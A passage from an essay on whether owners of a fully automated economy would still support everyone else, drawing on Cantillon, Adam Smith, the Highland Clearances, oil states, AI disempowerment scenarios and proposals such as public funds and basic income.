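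Owners could share this cost through insurance, at $10,000 per person for each drug. AI might also make research much cheaper. But a company usually has to test a drug on hundreds or thousands of patients to learn whether it is safe and works. If only ten owners have the disease, they are too few for a large trial, however much money they have. Unless researchers could replace most human testing, owners would still need other people as patients, though not as paying customers.

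## Whether the rich would employ everyone else in personal service

Medical trials might give owners a use for some people, but would not provide most people with a living. A more hopeful version of premise 5 is that owners would hire everyone else. Rich people have long spent part of their surplus on cooks, footmen, musicians and guards. If machines did all the necessary work, owners could spend far more on other people's time and attention.

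### Cantillon's spare workers

Cantillon estimated that 25 working adults could supply 100 people with necessities, and he asked what the other 75 would do. He supposed that about a third of the population was too young or too old for daily work, and that another sixth were landowners, sick people or entrepreneurs who did not work with their hands. That left 25 who could work but were not needed to produce necessities. Some became soldiers or servants in well-to-do households. Others made finer versions of the necessities, such as fine linen instead of coarse.

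He would have preferred them to mine metals and make durable tools, which add to a country's wealth. But if there was not enough useful work, he accepted employing them on ornaments and amusements. He recalled that the philosopher Diogenes rolled his tub about during a siege of Corinth so that he would not seem idle while others worked. Landowners' tastes decided which of these jobs existed, just as they decided what the fields grew. If machines took over the necessary work, another 25 people would need jobs of this kind, and landowners would have to want twice as much service and finery.

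Service was common in early modern England. Kussmaul (1981) reports in *Servants in Husbandry in Early Modern England* that servants made up 13.4% of the population in 63 parish listings dated between 1574 and 1821. She infers that about 60% of people aged 15 to 24 were servants. But most were ploughmen, carters, dairymaids and apprentices who lived with their employers. Mansell (2025) writes in *Five reasons why service in the past was not like Downton Abbey* that most worked in homes of modest means, as the only servant. A woman in service might milk cows, spin, reap corn and sell produce at market.

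These servants' employers mainly wanted the work done, and a farmer with a milking machine does not need a dairymaid. Service was also a stage of life for many of these young people, who learned skills and saved their wages until they could marry and set up a household. The 13.4% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people the rich would hire for company, comfort or display.

### Retainers and diamond buckles

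Some great lords did support large numbers of people whose work they hardly needed. Adam Smith explained why in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In a country without foreign trade or fine manufactures, a lord had nothing to exchange his surplus food for, so he could only use it to feed people, even a thousand of them if there was enough. These retainers could give him only obedience in return. His tenants, who paid very low rents, depended on him in much the same way. Smith repeated a story that the Earl of Warwick fed 30,000 people a day at his manors, though he suspected the number was exaggerated.

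A lord with such followers could judge disputes and lead men to war because everyone on his estate would back him. A king who tried to collect even a small debt there risked something close to a civil war. Smith's most recent example was Cameron of Lochiel, a Scottish Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded £500 a year but who took 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745.

Trade then gave lords other things to buy. Smith wrote that they gave up the price of maintaining a thousand men for a year, and the men's obedience with it, for "a pair of diamond buckles, perhaps". They dismissed their retainers, removed the tenants they did not need and raised the rents of the others. The lords eventually became "as insignificant as any substantial burgher or tradesman in a city". Smith probably overstates the role of luxuries, because Tudor kings also passed laws against private retinues.

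This history casts doubt on premise 5. The lords were hospitable while they had nothing better to buy, but the owners of an automated economy could buy almost anything. When lords turned to buying luxuries such as diamond buckles, they still paid wages indirectly, to the people who mined, cut and set the stones. Smith thought this spending might in total support as many people as the lords had once fed at their tables, or more. If machines made the buckles, none of the price would have to reach a worker.

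### Goods that people value because a human made them

Some products would lose much of their value if a machine made them. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects spending and jobs to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the person who provides the service. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, performers, craftspeople and hotel staff. Starbucks automated more and more of its coffee-making, concluded that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

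The mechanism Imas describes also moved Americans out of farming, which employed about 40% of them in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will again have money to spare, and Imas thinks they will spend much of it on things that other people want but cannot have.

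Two sets of experiments support this account of desire. In work with Kristof Madarasz, Imas found that people would pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that others, chosen at random, could not get it. With Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints. Exclusivity raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-made print by only 21%. The first result concerns exclusivity alone, so it would apply equally to a rare machine-made watch. The second links exclusivity to human work, but a preference about pictures may not extend to most of what people buy.

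The argument from status is older. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described how people buy expensive things to show their rank, a desire he thought general prosperity could never satisfy. If every household had a machine that could make any product at no cost, designer shoes would no longer impress anyone. Human time would still be scarce, so people who wanted to stand out would pay for things that took a lot of it.

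Some everyday evidence supports this. Handmade furniture and clothes became luxuries after factories learned to make cheap versions. But many shirtmakers now embroider initials on factory-made shirts to make them look handmade, so machine-made goods can also imitate the signs of human work. The thought experiment also assumes away much of the problem, because people who owned such a machine would not need a wage to live on.

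People also want human work for reasons other than status. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, says that people value art partly because a person made it, and enjoy watching others test the limits of human ability. Chess computers have been unbeatable for years, yet by 2022 human chess was more popular than at any time since 1972. Susskind warns, however, that the tasks left for people may not pay enough to live on; chess has millions of fans but supports few full-time players.

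### Would the demand last?

The economist Philip Trammell is more doubtful in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a formula that favours human work more than one might expect:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is a person's satisfaction, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. The first small amount of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the same amount of human services. But people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful, and the price of the goods falls faster than their quantity rises. If L stays at 1, human services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild liking for human work could therefore be enough to keep wages a high share of income.

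Trammell does not expect this, because the formula leaves out new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors keep creating products that no number of horses could replace. AI would presumably invent new products even faster.

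Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free, and Trammell thinks that much human entertainment could lose its audience in the same way. The rich can also compete for status through scarce things other than human time, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, or over who has the largest fortune.

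Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, finds that wages account for 6 to 8 more cents of each dollar spent by Americans at the 90th percentile of income than of each dollar spent by those at the 10th. As the country grew richer, this tendency should have raised labour's share of income, and until the early 1980s it roughly offset the replacement of workers by machines. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and labour's share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. The spending figures also count the wages of everyone who helped to make a product, including accountants and lorry drivers whom the customer never meets, so they overstate how much rich people pay for human contact.

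Imas replies that craftsmen lost out to factories because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that this may change once ordinary goods are cheap enough. He suggests looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell objects that billionaires can choose only among today's products. Likewise, a rich medieval Englishman's household accounts would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money now. Trammell has the better argument about labour's long-run share of income. Imas concedes that this share may shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial.

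People may also care less whether a worker is human as machines improve. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation of about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a person. This suggests that some of the present preference for humans is a preference for good work, although the survey did not measure what people actually buy. The HBS AI Institute, in its summary of the research, advises companies to keep people in morally sensitive tasks, where demand for human workers may last longest.

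### What a tenth of income would pay for

Suppose that owners receive 95% of the income from machine production and everyone else receives 5%. Suppose also that people in both groups spend a share h of their income on human services, and that all of this money goes to people who are not owners. Their share of total income is then

h + 0.05(1 − h)

If h is a tenth, they receive 14.5% of all income, of which 10 points come from service work. In the United States today, wages and benefits are somewhat more than half of income, and the table uses 55% as a round figure. The last column shows how many times larger output would have to be for everyone else to earn as much in total as workers do now.

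| Share of income spent on human services | Everyone else's share of income | Output needed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5.6% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 9.8% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 3.8 |
| 17% | 21% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 33.5% | 1.6 |
| 53% | 55% | 1.0 |

Two of these rows have a rough basis in current data. Trammell notes that wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US output. At the other extreme, Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar work, a little under a third of all jobs. If they earn average pay, their wages are about 17% of income. But most of their customers are wage earners, or governments that tax wage earners, and in a post-labour economy owners would have to replace nearly all of that spending.

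Whether a tenth would be enough depends on how rich the economy is. If machines brought in the invented estate's 1,000 sacks without any peasants, and the owner spent a tenth of the harvest on servants, those 100 sacks would keep 14 families alive and the other 86 would starve. If the machines brought in 10,000 sacks, a tenth would give all 100 families 10 sacks each, more than the seven and a half they kept when they worked the land. A share that would have meant famine in any agrarian society could therefore provide a comfortable living in a very productive one.

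Output would have to grow 3.8 times for 14.5% of income to match today's wages, which would take about 67 years at 2% a year and 14 years at 10%. If wages fell faster than output grew, people would be poorer in the meantime. They might also be poorer than the table implies if owners bid up the price of land and housing, or if most of the service income went to a few famous performers.

### A few employers

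Owners might not have enough work for everyone else. If they were 1% of adults, each would have to employ 99 others. Working 40 hours a week, those 99 could keep about 24 people attending the owner at all times. Cantillon, who valued large retinues partly for their use in war, gave a nobleman with 50 domestic servants as his example of a grand household. Owners could have many of the 99 weave cloth or build furniture elsewhere, but they would eventually run out of room for the goods.

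In the past, servants had many more employers to choose from. Even in 1931, when live-in service was declining, 4.8% of private families in England and Wales had a resident servant, according to A Vision of Britain's *1931 Census of England and Wales, General Report, Table 63*. More than three-quarters of those families had only one. If a tenth as many families had held the same income, they would probably have hired fewer servants in total and spent more on other things.

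Service has also often had low status. In the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* titled *Of the Accumulation of Capital, or of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, Smith wrote that a menial servant's work "adds to the value of nothing", whereas a factory worker adds to the value of the materials. Few economists would now agree, and some service workers, such as nurses and musicians, can be widely admired. Dependence on an employer is a more serious concern. Mansell describes servants in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England who received only bed and board, which made it hard for them to leave. In 1596 Agnes Durram, a servant in Devon who shared a bed with her widowed mistress, faced having to share it with the mistress's lover as well.

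The number of customers people had would largely determine how dependent they became. Smith observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers owes something to all of them but does not absolutely depend on any one. A music teacher with forty pupils can refuse an insulting request from one of them and lose only a fortieth of her income. A servant in a household of 99 who refused would lose his whole income, and the only other employers would be a few owners whose households were already full.

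## What happened when owners stopped needing the population

If personal service could not support most people, premise 5 would depend on owners or governments providing for people with nothing to sell. Lords and rulers had reason to keep peasants alive because they needed them to farm, fight and provide revenue. Machines that could do all of this would remove that need, so the survival of peasants is weak evidence about whether people whom nobody needs would survive. Cases in which owners or rulers stopped depending on a population are better evidence.

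### The inequality frontier without a floor

The inequality possibility frontier also depends on the rich needing the poor. On the frontier, the maximum Gini is 1 − s/m, where s is the subsistence minimum and m is mean income. Milanovic and colleagues included s because a person who took all the income would "soon be all alone", and the society would end with that person's death. They add in a footnote that if s is zero, the maximum Gini is 1 at any level of income.

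Let f be the least that owners can leave each non-owner without losing anything themselves. The maximum Gini becomes 1 − f/m. On an agrarian estate, f is about equal to s, because the owners need peasants who are fed well enough to bring in the harvest. If machines do all the work, f can fall to zero, and even a poor economy could reach a Gini of 1.

A Gini of 1 could not last, because people with no income die. Once only owners were left, the Gini would measure inequality among them and might be quite low, even though they had shared nothing with the people who died.

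Higher output makes it much cheaper to keep everyone alive. The cost, as a share of total income, is s/m.

| | Mean income, in multiples of the subsistence minimum | Share of income needed to keep everyone at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium, about 1000 | 1.8 | 56% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 21% |
| United Kingdom, 1999 | 66 | 1.5% |
| An economy ten times richer than that | 660 | 0.15% |

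Automation could therefore reduce both what owners lose by letting people starve and the cost of feeding them. Byzantine landowners had a strong reason to leave more than half of all income to other people, whereas the owners of a very rich automated economy would not, though they could feed everyone for less than they might spend on yachts. The figures in the last row hold only if subsistence costs no more than before, which may not be true if machines compete with people for land and energy.

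### The Highland Clearances

Landowners in the Scottish Highlands lost much of their need for tenants between about 1760 and 1860. Highland chiefs had valued tenants partly as fighters, as Cameron of Lochiel did in the rebellion of 1745. The government defeated that rebellion in 1746 and extended its control over the region. According to Devine (1987), landlords could then treat land mainly as a source of income, but major changes began at least two decades later, when growing towns in the south wanted more wool and meat.

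Sheep farmers paid much more rent than small tenants. On the Strathy estate in Sutherland, eighteen families had paid £185 a year in total for land that a single sheep farmer then rented for £400. Sheep also needed hardly any workers, and the usual advice was to employ one shepherd for every 600. But in winter they needed the low ground where the tenants lived and grew their food.

For a time, tenants could still offer military service. Landlords raised regiments for the British army by promising land to those who served. A letter in *Sutherland Estate Management*, a collection of the estate's correspondence, describes how a representative of the estate went from farm to farm without openly asking for recruits. He asked the tenants about their land, and finally asked what rent the farm would bring "in the hands of one Tenant". He expected this to affect them more than any speech.

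Between about 1810 and 1825, the estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people from inland valleys to the coast. Devine reports that the county had 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, though another estimate is about 95,000 as early as 1808. At one shepherd for every 600 sheep, 130,000 sheep needed about 217 shepherds.

The planners thought the move would help everyone. Richards explains in *The Mind of Patrick Sellar (1780-1851)* that they expected it to raise rents, free the people from periodic famine and save the landlord the cost of relief. They gave each family about two acres, which they chose as too little to live on so that people would have to take up fishing or other work. Some tenants rioted, and the authorities sent soldiers. Patrick Sellar collected the estate's rents, arranged removals and leased some of the cleared land himself. In 1816 a jury acquitted him of charges that included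 culpable homicide, and he later had almost £30,000 to spend on an estate of his own.

On the west coast and in the Hebrides, landlords at first wanted more people. Kelp, an alkali made by burning seaweed, employed 25,000 to 30,000 workers by 1815. While kelp was profitable, landlords tried to keep their tenants from leaving, and a law of 1803 made emigration harder. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper alkalis ruined the trade. The price of kelp in Liverpool fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to less than £4 in 1828. Parliament had repealed the emigration law by then. In 1841 a parliamentary committee concluded that the region had at least 45,000 too many people. During the potato famine of 1846–56, landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people emigrate. Many tenants faced eviction whether or not they accepted a paid passage.

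During the famine, the government told landlords that they were responsible for feeding destitute tenants. Some spent so much on relief that they went bankrupt. But landlords also paid for tenants to leave, because they might face a permanent legal duty to feed the poor. Making owners support the people on their land protects those people only if the owners cannot remove them.

Most of the evicted survived, and the population of the Highlands kept growing until about 1851. Life had already been precarious before the Clearances, with frequent food shortages. New arable farms in the south and east of the region hired many of those who had lost their land, and others found work in Glasgow, Canada or Australia. In a fully automated world economy, nobody could move to a place where employers still needed workers.

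Crofters, the small tenants who remained, won security of tenure in 1886, though landlords needed them no more than in 1850. But crofters had occupied land and refused to pay rent, many had gained the vote in 1884, and the public sympathised with them. The protection came about 70 years after the clearances in inland Sutherland, too late to help the families evicted there.

### Horses after the tractor

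In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief expected human labour to become less important, as horses had when farmers bought tractors. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before when tractors replaced them. Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered their feed. If a horse costs 200 a year to keep and a tractor can do the same work for 150, a farmer will pay no more than 150 for the horse's work, so the horse is still useful but not worth keeping. A person whose work an AI system could do more cheaply might likewise be offered too little to live on.

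Feeding the horses had also taken about a quarter of American cropland, which people then took back for their own use. Cantillon had worried about the opposite, that landowners' horses would take land from people. Machines that need land or energy could likewise make those resources too expensive for people.

The comparison is much weaker as a forecast of what would happen to people without jobs. Horse numbers fell largely because farmers chose to breed fewer of them. Horses also owned nothing and could not vote, strike or rebel. Even though their work lost its value, the United States now has more than six million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Leontief's example shows how a market can value work at less than the worker's upkeep, but people would have other ways to get an income.

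### States that live on oil

People in oil states can vote or rebel, at least in principle, but the government gets much of its money from wells that need few workers. Equatorial Guinea, Oman and Norway have had very different results.

| | Equatorial Guinea | Oman | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 2023 | about $7,000 | about $22,000 | about $88,000 |
| Life expectancy, 2023 | 64 | 80 | 83 |
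| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 263 | 159 | about 15 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 109 | 9 | about 3 |
| Where oil income goes | Largely to the president's circle | Public services, state jobs and benefits | A public fund that helps to finance the state |

Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) gives the child mortality figures for Equatorial Guinea and Oman. The other figures are rounded and based on World Bank and United Nations data. Oman's greater wealth today does not fully explain the difference between the two countries. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler from that decade through the period the mortality figures cover.

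Eibl and Hertog think that Oman's rulers shared more because they were in greater danger. In the 1960s and 1970s they faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, whose Marxist leaders came to want to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. Schools and clinics were a way to reduce popular support for such movements. Oil revenue let the rulers pay for them without giving up much of their family's income or spending less on the army.

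They then tested the idea on countries around the world. Fifteen years after an organised movement to replace the central government appeared, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without such a movement. Inequality in health care and education also fell. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better public services do little to satisfy people who want their own state. Countries without oil did not respond this way either, since they had less money to share.

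This matters for premise 5 because Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded to share and largely chose not to. Oman's rulers had both the money and a reason to fear their own people. Eibl and Hertog argue that once a welfare system exists, it tends to last because cutting it gives opponents a cause. But AI could give rulers less reason to fear their people if it let a government watch everyone and fight without relying on soldiers.

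A small concession may also be worse than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil income can prevent conflict, but giving away a small share can trigger it. In their analysis, direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively.

Gulf governments reserve most benefits for citizens. Foreigners make up roughly two-fifths of Oman's population and most of Qatar's. They receive wages while an employer wants them and usually have to leave when the job ends. A state can be generous to people it does not need and still exclude many others, as Rome did with its grain dole.

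Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Its public fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly $9,000 per person, through the national budget rather than as cheques to individuals. Norway is good evidence that voters can control income from a resource that few of them help to produce. But most adult Norwegians still work, and their taxes still matter to the state.

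### Whether oil weakens democracy

Norway's experience would be less reassuring if oil usually weakened democracy, as the political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001. In data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule. He also found some support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy loyalty, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their countries can grow richer without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

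Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. They followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to weaken democracy. They judged that only eight of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and found that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as countries with little or no oil. After 1980, the countries with little or no oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers. Andersen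 and Ross also point out that many oil states became more democratic, but more slowly than other countries, so their progress does not prove that oil was harmless.

That is a strong reply, and the timing fits the theory that the harm comes from governments controlling the money. But the pattern is different in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

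Most of this dispute concerns whether dictatorships become democratic. A rich democracy that automated its economy would have a different problem, because its citizens could already vote. Research by Masi and Ricciuti suggests that this difference matters. They found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with already fairly strong democracies did not.

### The same argument about AI

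*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from oil to AI. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on people to function. A government has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to pay tax, and its soldiers can refuse to shoot at a crowd. If AI earned the revenue and operated the weapons, people would lose that influence even if nobody had planned it.

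Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of decline. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a basic income while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks very rich. Even the owners might not be safe, because competition would push companies and governments to let AI make more of their decisions. This goes further than Carvalho's worry about wealth concentrating among a few people.

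They accept that transfers could help people in the first case, but object that transfers make everyone more dependent on the state. A government funded by taxes has to bargain with its citizens. If citizens rely on government payments, much of that bargaining power passes to the state. A legal right to income is therefore only as secure as the political system that enforces it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior workers. States and companies would earn their money from AI and have little reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer needed skilled workers would have less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine also fear that a country that taxed its AI industry to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not.

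Drago and Laine do not think this outcome is inevitable. They propose protecting against AI disasters without centralising control, spreading AI among ordinary people and strengthening democratic institutions. At first, AI would help people work better, but that would keep them economically useful only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. In the long run, they want everyone to have some control over AI that acts for them, which would make people's income depend more on ownership than on work.

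Both works explain well why people would lose bargaining power, but their predictions of how far governments would neglect those people are less convincing. Rich countries already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it, including the very old and the severely disabled. If incentives alone determined how governments treat people, Oman and Equatorial Guinea should have been more alike, since both governments depended on oil revenue.

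*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Factories, power grids and research laboratories still depend on human institutions, so serious unrest or a collapse in public services could delay automation and give people more time to respond. This protection would weaken once machines could build, repair and defend the whole system.

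### Votes, pensions and cheaper goods

Several replies to these arguments begin with the welfare state. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spend about 21% of output on pensions, health care, benefits and other social programmes. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet few politicians propose to stop supporting them.

Pensioners are a useful but imperfect precedent. Many paid contributions for decades and believe they earned their pensions. Their children often work and would otherwise have to support them. Highland tenants who had given military service also believed they had earned their land, but the law did not recognise their claim. Unlike the tenants, pensioners have legal rights and vote at high rates.

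Working-age people without jobs usually receive less generous support. Governments keep their benefits low partly to encourage them to find work, but that reason would disappear if there were hardly any jobs. The unemployed are now a minority that other voters can ignore, but people without wages would then make up almost the entire electorate and have good reason to vote for transfers.

Rising output would make those transfers easier to afford. If wages and benefits now make up 55% of income, replacing that amount would take 55% of income at today's output, but 5.5% if output were ten times as large. The 21% that OECD governments already spend would be enough once output reached about 2.6 times today's level, though it would also have to cover the services it pays for now.

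Governments would need to collect the money differently, because much of their revenue now comes from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes, and AI companies could move some of their computing too. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, so countries can cooperate on this, but enforcement has been uneven.

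Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it. A land tax would help with one of the worst outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI companies bid up the price of land. The tax would bring in more money just when people needed more help to pay for food and housing, while a fixed cash payment would buy less and less.

Owners may also give money away, and some might support a basic income to keep their customers. Americans donate about 2% of national output to charity each year. If output were ten times as large, the same share would equal a fifth of today's output. But much of what Americans donate goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and people who depended on donations would have no right to demand them.

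The strongest objection to relying on votes is that mass democracy developed while states needed mass armies and skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians may lose interest in keeping democracy once states no longer need either. No country has tested this, because every democracy still depends on its people's work. The crofters' success in 1886 is encouraging because they gained rights from their landlords even though the landlords did not need them. But the crofters were a small group in a country whose economy still depended on ordinary workers.

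### Shares, dividends and basic income

People who already own part of the economy would not have to rely entirely on transfers. About six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through retirement accounts, according to Gallup surveys, but most own very little. Federal Reserve figures show that the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of all shares by value, and the poorer half about 1%.

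Faster growth would make even small holdings more valuable, but many people could not afford to wait for it. If a family with $20,000 in shares lost its wages, it might have to sell the shares within a year and would then receive nothing from later growth.

A public fund can prevent this by owning shares that no individual can sell. Reich has proposed one that would hold half of all AI shares. Alaska's smaller, oil-financed fund has paid residents a dividend almost every year since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

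The dividend has been less secure than the fund. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. Since 2016 Alaska's politicians have usually paid less than the original formula would give, to fund public services without introducing an income tax. They did this even though nearly every adult who receives the dividend can vote.

Inflation can have a similar effect. In 2010 Iran cut its energy subsidies and began paying most residents 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the time. The amount stayed the same for years while prices rose many times over. Payments that rise automatically with output or with the price of necessities would protect people better, as long as governments did not change the rule.

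Trials of basic income have mostly tested how recipients behave. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients spent more on food, rent and helping other people, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. This is useful evidence against the fear that payments make people idle, but the trial didn't test whether rich people would keep funding such payments for decades, since donors had set aside the money in advance.

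People in countries without large AI companies would be the least protected. Their governments would have few owners to tax, and the people themselves could not vote in the countries where the owners lived. According to the World Bank, about 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2025. Paying each of them $3 a day would cost about half a percent of world output, measured at the same prices. The main donor countries gave 0.33% of their income in foreign aid in 2024, and much of that did not go to the poorest people. Getting money to the right people can be difficult, especially in a war, but the sums are already small for rich countries, and hundreds of millions of people remain in extreme poverty.
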